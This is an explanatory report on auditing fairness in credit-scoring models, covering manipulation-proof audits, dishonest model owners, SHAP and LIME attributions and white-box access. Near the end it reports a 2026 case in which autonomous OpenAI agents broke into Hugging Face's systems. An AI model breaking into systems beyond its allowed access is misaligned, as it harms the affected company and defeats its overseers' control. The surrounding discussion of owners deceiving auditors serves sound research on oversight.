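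The declaration also comes from the firm under audit. In the opinion article *Fade to grey*, Le Merrer and Tredan (2026) argue that each assumption about the model makes an audit more efficient but also more dependent on what the firm discloses. They recommend assuming as little as possible and checking the remaining assumptions by outside means, such as legal access to the firm's servers. In the cut-off example, ten queries were enough only because the lender did use a single income cut-off, and the ten answers could not have shown that it did.

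### How far the gap can move

Verma and colleagues calculated how much an owner with unlimited capacity could increase the gap after an audit of $B$ cases. They call the group with the higher approval rate the privileged group. A new model widens the gap if it approves members of that group whom the audited model denied, or denies members of the other group whom the audited model approved. Let $N$ be the number of people in these two categories together, and let $s_{\max}$ be the size of the larger group. Then

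$$\Delta(h')-\Delta(h)\ \ge\ \max\left\{\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}},\,0\right\}$$

where $h'$ is the most unequal model that the owner could deploy. Each audited case protects at most one of the $N$ decisions, so at least $N-B$ remain free to change, and each of those shifts one group's approval rate by at least $1/s_{\max}$.

If two groups of 500 applicants have approval rates of 60% and 50%, the privileged group has 200 denials and the other has 250 approvals, so $N$ is 450. If the auditor checks 100 cases, the gap in approval rates can grow by at least $(450-100)/500$, or 70 percentage points, from 10 points to 80.

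When the groups are equal in size, the bound is exact only if all 100 audited cases are among those 450. An auditor who doesn't yet know the decisions can't ensure this. A random sample of 100 would include about 45 of them, leaving 405 free to change, so the gap could grow by 81 points.

| Cases audited, out of 1,000 | Possible growth, best-chosen cases | Possible growth, random sample |
|---|---|---|
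| 0 | 90 points | 90 points |
| 100 | 70 points | 81 points |
| 300 | 30 points | 63 points |
| 425 | 5 points | 52 points |
| 945 | 0 points | 5 points |

An auditor using a random sample would have to check nearly every applicant to ensure that the approval gap could grow by no more than 5 points. This is no easier with a larger lender, because the possible growth depends on the share of applicants audited. With 50,000 applicants per group and the same approval rates, a random sample of 18,800 per group estimates the gap to within about one point. A model that gave the same answers on that sample could still have a gap 56 points wider.

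An audit set for measuring the gap should be representative, while one for limiting later changes should concentrate on the decisions whose reversal would do the most harm. Verma and colleagues derive a second bound for an auditor who checks equal numbers from each group and whose audit set must reproduce the true gap to within a fixed tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, the guaranteed growth in the example rises from 70 points to 78.5.

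### Why measured changes are smaller

Verma and colleagues also searched for the most unequal logistic regression or small neural network that agreed with a set of audit answers. They used data on school results, reoffending and German credit. The gap grew by much less than the bound allows. For logistic regression on the reoffending data, the gap could hardly grow once the auditor had checked about 50 cases.

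The main reason is that the owner can't change one of these models' decisions in isolation. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the auditor knows that the model approved one applicant and denied another who was slightly poorer, the owner has little room to change decisions on applicants in between. Changing a weight to deny one more woman may also change the decision on an audited man, which the rules forbid. Neural networks give the owner more freedom, and in the experiments their gaps could change more.

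These measurements may understate the risk for neural networks, however, because a search can miss the most unequal model and a lender may use a much larger network than the one tested, which had layers of 50 and 30 units. It is safe to conclude that the worst case greatly overstates the risk for simple models and may be closer to the truth for very flexible ones.

The bound also assumes an owner who wants the gap to be as large as possible, whereas lenders want profit. A model that approved nearly all of one group and hardly anyone in the other would lose money and attract complaints. The danger for a regulator is a smaller, profitable increase in the gap, perhaps from 10 points to 20. The bound shows that the audit answers alone don't rule out such an increase, but it doesn't show how likely one is.

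### Information from outside the audit

In the audits described so far, the auditor knows only the model's answers. Outside information can help, especially with a related problem, where the owner gives the auditor different answers from the ones real applicants get.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who has a private set of cases with known correct answers. For a lender, these could be past applicants whose repayments are on record. The auditor measures how often the model's answers disagree with the records. If the model a lender actually uses should be wrong about 15% of the time, but the answers given to the auditor are wrong 25% of the time, they probably come from a different model.

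The cases have to stay private. If the owner knows what the auditor will accept as plausible, and some set of answers is both plausible and fair, the auditor cannot detect a dishonest owner from the answers alone. Public benchmark data are therefore a poor basis for this check.

Even with private data, the chance of detection depends on $\delta$, the distance between the recorded outcomes and the nearest set of answers with no gap between the groups, and $\tau$, the largest disagreement the auditor will tolerate. If $\delta$ is zero, the records show no gap, so equal approval rates look natural and the check detects nothing. As $\delta$ approaches $\tau$, detection becomes certain. The calculation assumes that every model within the tolerance is equally likely, since the auditor has no better information.

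Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method on US employment data and celebrity photographs, with up to 5,000 audited cases. Depending on the task, an owner could hide a gap of 10 to 20 points. More data prevented this in only one of the four settings they plotted, recognising whether a person was smiling. That task is easy, so good models make few mistakes and the tolerance can be strict.

Predicting who will repay a loan is much harder, as the reconstructed model in the audit of personal loans showed. A tolerance wide enough for honest credit models would leave a lot of room for dishonest answers. In the experiments, the researchers used a strict tolerance, the error rate of the best model they could train, which would make an honest lender with an average model look suspicious.

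A second source of answers avoids the problem of prediction. Instead of asking whether an answer is correct, the auditor checks whether it matches the decision that the lender gave elsewhere, for example to a real applicant or through a public website. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* gives the chance of catching false answers in this way. If $m$ of $n$ audit answers are false, the auditor has $k$ check cases, and each has a probability $q$ of being unrecognisable to the owner, then

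$$P(\text{detection}) = 1-\left(1-\frac{q\,m}{n}\right)^{k}$$

A few false answers are hard to catch. In an audit of 400 cases split evenly between two groups, two false answers are enough to shift the estimated gap by one point. With 50 check cases and $q=0.8$, the auditor would notice them only 18% of the time. More check cases would raise that chance, but each requires a real decision from outside the audit. An auditor with access to the model's internals may also be able to detect false answers from its activations.

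### An audit set the owner cannot see

The game assumes that the owner knows which decisions it has to preserve. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* describes a way to hide those decisions from the owner. The auditor and the owner agree on a large set of candidate cases, and the owner commits to the model's answers on all of them. The auditor then retrieves a random subset of the answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that lets someone read entries from a database without its operator learning which ones.

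Each retrieval takes only about 0.03 seconds for a database of 128 mebibytes and under four seconds for one of 8 gibibytes. The owner has to process more cases than in an ordinary audit, but the auditor sees no more answers, which matters to a lender worried about trade secrets.

The paper compares this protocol with an ordinary audit of the same size when an owner hides half of its gap by giving false answers. With 50 check cases, the calculated chance of detection rose from 20% to 36% for sex in credit default data, and from 68% to 90% for race in reoffending data. For a language group that made up 8% of a hate-speech dataset, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

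These figures come from formulas and probably overstate the benefit. The theorem behind them establishes how many false answers would be enough to pass with a chosen probability, but it doesn't show that fewer would not be enough. If fewer were enough, detection would be less likely than in the table of results. The protocol also covers only the agreed candidates, so those candidates have to resemble the people the lender serves.

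A secret audit set should help more against a later change of model. If a new model changes 5% of decisions, and the auditor has secretly kept the old model's answers to 100 random cases, the chance that all 100 answers stay the same is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. The auditor would almost certainly notice the change by resubmitting those cases to the model in service. This works for a lender of any size, because the probability depends on the share of decisions changed, not the number of applicants.

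The check works only if the owner answers the resubmitted cases with the model it really uses, and the auditor can't verify that from the answers. Even then, a changed answer shows only that the model has changed. Lenders retrain models for good reasons, so the auditor would still have to find out whether the new one is less fair.

### More than one audit

A second audit can answer that question. If the lender's approval rates for the two groups have moved from 60% and 50% to 70% and 40%, a new random sample of 100 applicants per group would give a gap of about 30 points, plus or minus 13, which excludes the old gap of 10. These 200 queries are enough to detect the change, whereas a random first audit would have had to cover more than three quarters of all applicants to rule it out in advance.

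Repeated audits therefore replace a guarantee about all future models with a series of estimates, each valid for the model in use at the time. The lender could still use a different model between audits, and the regulator needs a new sample for each one. The betting test described earlier reduces this sampling burden because it lets an auditor collect decisions continuously without raising the rate of false alarms. Verma and colleagues leave repeated audits and monitoring after deployment to future work, so their bound doesn't establish how often a regulator should repeat an audit.

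Repeating an audit also helps little if the owner can recognise the auditor. A lender normally verifies identities and credit records, so a regulator can't easily submit invented applicants unnoticed. The regulator can use the lender's records of real decisions instead, but then has to trust that they are complete and genuine.

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit shared among many auditors, such as employers or hospitals, who each have their own private cases. In each round, every auditor submits a few cases to the model and shares only four counts: how many people it asked about in each of two groups, and how many in each group got a favourable decision. Adding up these counts gives the overall gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions without revealing anyone's data. Averaging the auditors' separate gaps would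 be less reliable, because each auditor may see a very different mix of people.

Sharing the work creates a new risk, as some auditors may secretly work for the model's owner. When 22 auditors of a language model that classified comments exchanged results only once, two dishonest auditors could make an unfair model look fair. Working in rounds limits how much each auditor can contribute at once and lets the others give less weight to anyone whose reports change suspiciously. With 23% of auditors dishonest, this approach kept the error in the estimated gap between 2 and 5 points, while established methods for ignoring outliers had errors of up to 26 points.

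The protocol assumes that the owner can't tell audit queries from normal use, and the experiments don't test what happens if it can. The defence also relies on an honest auditor's results staying consistent. If the owner updated the model halfway through the audit, honest auditors' reports would change too, and the other auditors might wrongly stop trusting them. Models close to the permitted gap remain the hardest to judge, because a small error can reverse the verdict.

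### Audits that allow for updates

A fully manipulation-proof audit can be too strict for an honest lender. Ajarra and Basu (2026) point out in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* that the audit set in Yan and Zhang's method can nearly determine the whole model. An owner who had to preserve the model's answers on that set could hardly update the model, even to adapt to a volatile market. Such an audit also comes close to copying the model. The method in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* reduces this risk.

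Ajarra and Basu instead have the owner declare the family from which it will choose its next model, such as random forests. Before this declaration, the auditor receives a random sample of cases with the current model's decisions, but does not need to know what type of model made them. In a weak audit, the auditor finds one model in the declared family whose gap is as close as possible to the current model's. In a strong audit, the auditor identifies every model in the family whose gap is within a set tolerance of the current model's, and the owner may pick any of them.

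The number of cases needed for a weak audit depends on what Ajarra and Basu call the statistical parity dimension of the new family. This dimension counts the patterns of unequal treatment between groups that the family can produce, and ignores differences between models that don't affect the comparison. For example, a linear classifier with two inputs can label three suitably placed applicants in all eight possible ways, but these labellings produce only five patterns. To estimate the gap to within $\varepsilon$, the auditor needs a number of cases at least proportional to the dimension divided by $\varepsilon^2$. Neither kind of audit is possible for families of unlimited capacity, which agrees with the theorem about random sampling.

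The formula for a weak audit of a finite family gives about 86,000 cases to guarantee a tolerance of 5 points with 95% confidence when choosing among 1,000 candidate models. This is an upper limit on the number needed, and the experiments used far fewer. They replaced a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest, on the reoffending and school data. With 1,000 cases, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 points on the reoffending data and 0.8 on the school data. Both errors are larger than the paper's half-point tolerance.

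In the four combinations of dataset and new model, at most 12.5% of the candidate models kept the gap within the tolerance. A lender that picked a replacement without checking would therefore probably change the gap by more than the tolerance, even without intending to. This is a reason to audit updates before deployment, even when the regulator doesn't suspect dishonesty.

If the current model has a gap of 20 points, every approved replacement will have roughly the same gap, so the regulator has to decide separately whether that gap is lawful. The applicant population must also stay similar, because the gap depends on who applies, and the lender must deploy one of the approved models. The regulator cannot confirm the deployment from the sample, though a cryptographic commitment to the chosen model might make that possible.

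## What explanations of decisions can establish

In the audits described so far, the auditor saw decisions and sometimes scores. A lender can also explain its decisions, or the auditor can work out explanations from the model's answers. Explanations can reveal differences that don't show up in approval rates, such as the vaguer denial reasons one language model gave for minority neighbourhoods. But every explanation simplifies the model and may leave out the behaviour the auditor cares about.

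A local explanation covers one decision, for example by showing that a low income lowered an applicant's score by 40 points. A global summary covers the whole model, for example by ranking its inputs by importance. Some models, such as a scorecard that adds up points for five inputs, need no separate explanation because people can read the rule itself.

Global summaries, such as partial dependence plots, can hide unequal treatment. To draw a partial dependence plot, the auditor gives every applicant the same value of one input, averages the scores, and repeats this for other values. Suppose each extra year in the same job raises men's scores by 10 points and lowers women's by 10. With equal numbers of men and women, the plot is flat and the input looks irrelevant. Plotting a separate line for each applicant would reveal the two patterns. Hansen (2023), in *Model-agnostic auditing a lost cause?*,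 questions whether audits that use such tools without access to the model's internals are valid when the stakes are high and interests conflict. This is a fair warning about plots but too broad as a general rule, because an auditor without that access can still soundly estimate an approval gap from a random sample of honest answers.

### Attributions for one loan application

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in a decision. Two of the best-known methods are LIME and SHAP.

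LIME approximates the model near one applicant. It generates variations on the application, collects the model's scores for them, and fits a simple model $g$, usually a weighted sum of the inputs:

$$\underset{g}{\arg\min}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $L$ measures how far $g$ differs from the real model $f$, the weights $\pi_x$ give more influence to variations that resemble the applicant, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions.

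Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, which divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. The inputs are the players, and they share the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. If $v(S)$ is the expected score when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known, and there are $M$ inputs, the attribution for input $i$ is

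$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The formula gives the average change in the expected score when input $i$ is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the inputs one at a time.

With two inputs there are only two orders, so the calculation can be done by hand. Suppose a lender's score is

$$f = 600 + 40\times\text{income} + 20\times\text{postcode}$$

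where "postcode" means the average income in the applicant's postcode, and both inputs are in standard deviations from their mean. Their correlation is 0.5, so someone who is one standard deviation below average on one input is expected to be half a standard deviation below on the other. An applicant who is one below on both scores 540, which is 60 points under the average.

If income comes first, the expected score drops by 50 points, 40 for the income itself and 10 because the postcode is probably poorer too. The postcode then accounts for the remaining 10. If the postcode comes first, the expected score drops by 40 points, 20 for the postcode itself and 20 because the income is probably low. Income then accounts for the remaining 20.

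| Calculation | Income | Postcode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | −50 | −10 | −60 |
| Postcode first | −20 | −40 | −60 |
| Average of both orders (conditional SHAP) | −35 | −25 | −60 |
| Correlation ignored (interventional SHAP) | −40 | −20 | −60 |

The last row uses interventional SHAP, which instead draws unknown inputs from the whole population, whatever the known inputs are. For a linear model, each attribution is then the input's weight times the difference between the input's value and its mean. LIME would recover the weights themselves, 40 and 20, apart from a small effect of the penalty.

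Now suppose the lender drops postcode from the model, so that the score is 600 + 40 × income. Interventional SHAP gives income −40 and postcode 0. If the auditor keeps postcode on the list of inputs to explain, conditional SHAP gives income −30 and postcode −10, although the model never receives the postcode.

Researchers disagree about which version to use, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). One group recommends the interventional version for almost every purpose because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Another prefers the conditional version for risk management because the interventional one tests the model on implausible people, such as someone with a very low income in the richest postcode.

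Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the question. A rejected applicant wants to know which inputs affected this model's prediction, which favours the interventional version. To test this, they trained a default model on loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub, ranked each applicant's inputs by attribution, and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more. But they measured success by the model's own predictions, so the test was likely to favour the version that follows the model most closely. The inputs also included age, which no applicant can change.

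An auditor looking for hidden proxies may prefer the conditional version. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that credit for an unused input can help diagnose redlining, where a lender uses a proxy to disadvantage certain neighbourhoods. The −10 for postcode is a weak clue of this kind, because it follows from the correlation between income and postcode, which the auditor could have measured directly, and an innocent rule based on income would produce it too.

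Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but then assumed independent inputs to simplify the calculation, which gives the interventional version. Two lenders who both report "SHAP values" may have calculated different things, so an audit report should state which version it used.

### When attributions do no better than guessing

Applicants may want to know whether a higher income would raise their score, and auditors may want to know whether the score reacts to some input at all. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of attribution methods cannot reliably answer such questions. The class consists of methods with two properties:

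- A method is *complete* if the attributions always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score over a baseline population, $\sum_j\phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb E[f(X)]$.
- A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution is what the method would give for that input's function alone.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the applicant.

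Take any two ways the score might respond to an input near the applicant, such as rising with income or falling with it. The theorem assumes that the baseline population includes people just outside the range in question. It also assumes a rich model class, meaning one that can combine either local response with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can. Then for any test based only on the attributions,

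$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A test's sensitivity is its probability of detecting the behaviour in the worst case where the behaviour is present, and its specificity is its probability of reporting no such behaviour in the worst case where it is absent. A coin toss gets 50% on both, and no test of this kind can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

When a model has a single input, completeness allows only one attribution, the applicant's score minus the average. Suppose two models that use only income both give an applicant 620 points against an average of 600. The attribution for income is 20 in both, even if the score rises with income around this applicant in one model and falls in the other, so the attribution can't establish whether a slightly higher income would raise the score. The averages can still match because the models' scores for people with very different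 incomes can offset the differences near this applicant. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs because it allows the proof to use models that depend on only one of them.

The theorem is about the worst case, and a lender's actual model may be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them on credit approval, and checked what happened when a single input moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the model's plain slope sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably.

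Part of this failure arose because the experiment used a high attribution as a sign that increasing the input would raise the output, as other researchers have done. That interpretation is wrong even for the linear score above, where income has an attribution of −40 but more income would raise the score. Dividing −40 by the applicant's difference from the mean, −1, gives the correct slope of 40. The theorem is stronger than the experiment here because it covers every way of interpreting the attributions, though only for rich model classes.

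Bilodeau and colleagues point out that an auditor can do better by asking the model directly. To find out whether the score reacts to an input, the auditor varies that input at random and watches for a change. If the score can't change faster than a known rate $L$, the auditor will detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$ with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

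after $n$ queries, with no false alarms. For a change of 0.01 within a distance of 0.05, and $L=1$, five queries are enough for 92%. The number grows exponentially when several inputs vary together, and in the paper's example with ten inputs it takes about 20,000 queries to exceed 90%.

Requiring a known rate of change is a restriction because many credit models are collections of decision trees, whose scores jump at certain values. Random queries may therefore miss a narrow range where the model behaves differently. Still, an auditor can test the behaviour directly with queries, but has to infer it from a summary when using attributions. An auditor who suspects that sex affects decisions should change the recorded sex and resubmit the application before computing any SHAP values.

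### Rankings that change when the lender retrains

Auditors often average the size of each input's SHAP values over many applicants and rank the inputs by that average. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it places one input above another whenever the model gives the first more importance. It is *stable* if it stays the same for every model the training procedure might produce. It is *complete* if it ranks every pair without ties. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues uses "completeness" in a different sense.

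The proof assumes that for each pair of inputs in a correlated group, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, training can produce one model in which income is more important and another in which the debt ratio is. Researchers call this the Rashomon property. A complete ranking must place one of the two inputs above the other. If a stable ranking places income higher, it does so for both models, so it is not faithful to the second, in which the debt ratio is more important.

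Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. The central result assumes only the Rashomon property. The deduction takes only a few lines, so the result's practical importance depends on how often that property holds, which a proof checker can't determine for a bank's data.

The paper derives the property for inputs that are interchangeable in the data, but correlation alone is not enough to produce it. In data on 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, yet their order of importance never changed across retrained models, because age mattered about three times as much. A simulation used five income inputs, such as salary and bonus, with correlations of 0.7. Across 25 models trained on the same task, 43.2% of the 6,602 denied applicants got a different main reason for denial depending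 on the model. Of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair of inputs whose order flipped in more than a tenth of retrained models.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions over about 25 retrained models and reporting near-equal inputs as ties. In the simulation, this gave every denied applicant a stable main reason, and 12.3% of cases had ties. The averaged ranking is useful for learning which inputs matter for this type of model. It is less suitable for explaining a particular denial, because 24 of the 25 models were not used in the decision.

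The paper also describes SHAP-based audits for proxy discrimination as a coin flip. That holds for two correlated inputs of similar importance when the auditors examine models from different training runs. Two auditors who examine the same deployed model with the same version of SHAP should get the same ranking, apart from sampling error. The ranking could still change when the lender next retrains the model, so a finding that postcode ranks below income shouldn't carry over to the new model.

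### Checking explanations against decisions

Researchers have shown that explanations can be made to look fair even when the model discriminates, as Popoola and Sheppard (2026) report in their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. An auditor who receives explanations from the lender therefore has reason to check them.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how much data such a check requires. In their set-up, each explanation consists of a region around the applicant and a simple rule meant to hold there. For example, a lender might explain a denial by saying that it denies everyone with an income below $25,000 and debts above 40% of income. The auditor sees a random sample of applicants with their decisions and explanations, and can't submit queries.

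The auditor checks the rule against the other applicants in the sample who fall in the same region. If many of them got loans, the explanation is wrong. The auditor chooses an error threshold $\gamma$, perhaps 10%, and estimates the share of explanations that fail for more than that fraction of their region.

The difficulty depends on the locality $\lambda$, the share of the population in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that every auditing method needs a number of applicants roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$ for some models and explanations. They also gave a method that needs only a number proportional to $1/\lambda$ to reach a fixed accuracy. To see about 100 people in a region that covers 1% of applicants, an auditor needs about 10,000 applicants. If the region covers one in a million, the auditor needs about 100 million.

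The region an explanation covers can become very small when a model has many inputs. In the paper's example, the data lie on three nested spheres and the model treats the middle one differently. Any linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either fails for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is less than one person in a billion.

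Loan applicants don't lie on nested spheres, and a lender whose model uses only a few inputs may be able to give rules that each cover many applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider Anchors auditable on tables with few columns. This method looks for the largest region where the decision stays mostly the same. Their framework doesn't cover SHAP, whose attributions come with neither a region nor a rule, so it is unclear which decisions would contradict them.

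With black-box access, the auditor could check this much more easily by generating 300 realistic applications inside the stated region and submitting them all. If the lender denied every one, the rule of three would put the exception rate below about 1% at 95% confidence, however rare such applicants are. This still assumes that the lender answers honestly and that the auditor chooses sensible test applications.

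Passing the check is only a minimum requirement. The rule about income and debts might predict every decision in its region and still omit that the lender applies a lower income limit to men. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue more generally that an explanation can match the decisions and still mislead in some other way.

### Explanations chosen for the regulator's concern

A regulator who can take in only a short description of a complex model must choose what it covers. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, treat this as a game between a regulator and a lender. The lender wants the most accurate prediction of repayment. The regulator also values accuracy but wants average predictions to differ less between groups.

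The regulator sees the model only through a linear regression of its predictions on a few variables, say five out of several hundred. The regulator sets the coefficients this regression must have, and the lender may choose any model that produces them. In equilibrium, the lender follows the regulator on the part of the model the regression captures and chooses the rest according to its own preferences.

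The regulator could instead ban complex models and allow only a linear formula with a few variables. That gives it full control but sacrifices accuracy. Let $f_L$ be the lender's preferred model, $f_R$ the regulator's, and $x_S$ the chosen variables. If both policies use the same variables, the regulator does better by allowing complex models exactly when

$$\min_\beta \mathbb E\bigl[(f_L-f_R-x_S^{\top}\beta)^2\bigr] < \min_\beta \mathbb E\bigl[(f_R-x_S^{\top}\beta)^2\bigr]$$

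In other words, the disagreement between the two must be easier to summarise than the regulator's own ideal model.

The same expression shows which variables the regulator should ask about. A generic explanation uses the variables that account for most of the variation in repayment, while a targeted one uses those that best capture the disagreement. If the concern is a gap between groups, the targeted explanation uses the variables that best predict group membership. Suppose past defaults drive most of the score but hardly differ between groups, while credit card limits matter less but differ a lot. A generic explanation would describe the role of past defaults and leave the lender free to use card limits in any way. If the same variables drove both repayment and the group difference, a targeted explanation would be no better than a generic one.

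Blattner and colleagues tried this on 518 variables from about 300,000 US credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They estimated minority status from names and addresses, trained models on 80% of the files, and tested them on the rest. Each model approved everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%.

| Model | Approval gap | Gap in average predicted repayment | Mean squared error |
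|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 points | 10.1 points | 0.093 |
| Complex, generic explanation | 0.9 points | 4.6 points | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.0 points | 4.0 points | 0.103 |
| Five-variable formula, lender's choice | 1.8 points | 6.2 points | 0.110 |
| Five-variable formula, regulator's choice | 1.0 points | 3.5 points | 0.114 |

Both kinds of explanation led to smaller approval gaps and better predictions than the five-variable formulas. The targeted explanation nearly removed the approval gap, with almost the same accuracy as the generic one. But average predictions still differed by 4 points, so a gap might reappear at a different cut-off. Targeting mattered less in a second application, where the regulator worried about losses in a recession. The squared error in the recession was 0.1555 with the targeted explanation and 0.1564 with the generic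 one.

The benefit comes from the constraint, since merely reading the five coefficients would not have changed the model. The theory also assumes that the regulator knows the data as well as the lender and can work out which coefficients to require. A real regulator would depend on the lender for much of this. The approval results cover only people who had obtained a card, so they may not hold for applicants lenders usually reject.

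There may also be a legal obstacle. The model never receives race, but the regulator picks the variables and coefficients to reduce a racial gap. Opponents could argue that the variables and coefficients are therefore intentional proxies for race, which Regulation B still forbids.

### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that firms and courts should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box models. She reasoned that a separate explanation must be wrong for some inputs, because an explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to it. Rudin also argued that carefully built interpretable models often predict about as well as complex ones on tables of meaningful inputs, such as credit records.

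The first argument is hard to dispute, and the theorems about attributions support it. If a lender publishes the formula 600 + 40 × income + 20 × postcode, nobody has to choose between versions of SHAP, and anyone can see that a higher income always raises the score. The formula also shows whether race or sex is an input. Simple models also tend to have low capacity, which leaves the owner less room to change decisions unnoticed after an audit.

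The credit-card results count against the second argument, but not decisively. The lender's five-variable formula had a squared error 18% higher than the unconstrained complex model's. But a linear formula with five variables is about as simple as a credit model can be, and Rudin's claim is about the best interpretable model an expert could build. A fair test would compare the complex model with a well-designed scorecard that used more of the 518 variables.

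A readable model can still disadvantage a group through correlated inputs. Chen and colleagues note that a linear model may depend, through these inputs, on a sensitive trait its designers deliberately left out. In the credit-card data, anyone could have read the lender's five-variable formula in full, and minority status was not an input, yet the formula approved minority applicants 1.8 points less often.

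That gap depends on who applies as well as on the formula, so an auditor could not have found it by reading the formula alone. But with data on the applicants, the auditor can easily trace a difference in average scores to the inputs of a linear formula. Suppose women's incomes are on average half a standard deviation below men's, and the average income in their postcodes is a tenth of a standard deviation lower. Their average score is then $40\times0.5+20\times0.1=22$ points lower, of which 20 come from income and 2 from postcode. The auditor can calculate this from group averages without querying the model. The approval gap takes more work to calculate because it also depends on the cut-off and the distribution of scores. If a disparate-impact claim follows, the lender still has to justify its use of income, and the formula contains no evidence about whether people with lower incomes default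 more often.

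## Access to weights and internal activations

Nobody can read the thousands or millions of weights in a neural network and see how the score depends on income, as an auditor can with a five-variable formula. But white-box access lets the auditor run calculations on the network that queries alone don't allow. These calculations can add little or a lot, depending on the audit.

### Gradients, activations and probes

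The gradient of a score $f$ lists its slope in each of the $d$ inputs:

$$\nabla f(x)=\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1},\dots,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right)$$

An auditor who can see only a model's scores can estimate the slope of the score with respect to each input by changing one input at a time, which takes 501 queries for a model with 500 inputs. An auditor who also has the weights can compute all 500 slopes in a single backward pass through the network.

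Gradients help most when a rule concerns the worst case. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether changing only the recorded sex can ever change a score a lot. Let $D(x)$ be the difference between the scores for the female and male versions of application $x$. The auditor starts from a real application and repeatedly takes a small step, of size $\eta$, in the direction in which $D$ grows fastest:

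$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,\nabla D(x_t)$$

If $D$ ends up large and the final application is plausible, the auditor has a counterexample that anyone can check with two queries. A small $D$ is inconclusive, because the search may have missed the peak. The method doesn't work on credit models made of decision trees, because their scores are flat between jumps and the gradient is almost always zero. With those models, the auditor can instead read off the values at which the score jumps.

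A network processes an application in layers, and a layer's activations are the numbers it passes on. To find out what information they contain, an auditor can train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. For example, the auditor runs several thousand applications from people of known sex through the model, records the activations $h$ at one layer, and fits

$$p(h)=\sigma(w^{\top}h+b)$$

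where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the probe correctly predicts the sex of 90% of new applicants, the layer contains information about sex.

Even if a probe can predict an applicant's sex from the model's activations, the model may not use that information. The network computes its activations from the application, so a probe that reads the application itself might predict sex just as well. To show that the model uses the information, the auditor has to change the activations and see whether the decision changes.

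### The case against relying on queries

Besides rare failures, Casper and colleagues give several reasons why queries are not enough. A black-box auditor can't test the parts of a system separately. If a lender rejects some applications by fixed rules before they reach its classifier, an auditor who finds a gap can't tell whether the rules or the classifier caused it. A system can also pass simple statistical tests of non-discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased. And when a black-box audit does find a fault, the usual remedy is to train the model on the failed examples, which may leave the cause in place.

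White-box access also lets auditors fine-tune a model, or train it a little further, to see whether it has abilities it doesn't normally show. This matters for general-purpose models but matters little for a classifier that only produces credit scores. The argument about separate parts applies to any lender.

Owners object that access would expose trade secrets and personal data. The concern about trade secrets is reasonable, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. But Goyal and colleagues point out that queries carry some of the same risks, because researchers have used them to work out a model's properties and extract training data. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run any analysis they like on a model without being able to copy its parameters. Secure rooms and legal duties of confidentiality, which other industries already use in audits, could add protection. Some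 companies deny that auditors need such access. Google told EU legislators in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

An owner who controls access can also narrow an investigation. Goyal and colleagues describe a 2026 case in which autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

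### How much access helps in three tasks

Goyal and colleagues asked whether an auditor can make up for limited access with more queries or computing power. For each of three tasks, including the two described earlier, they trained neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor, and varied the access, the amount of data and the size of the probe.

They scored two of the tasks by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a lie detector, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

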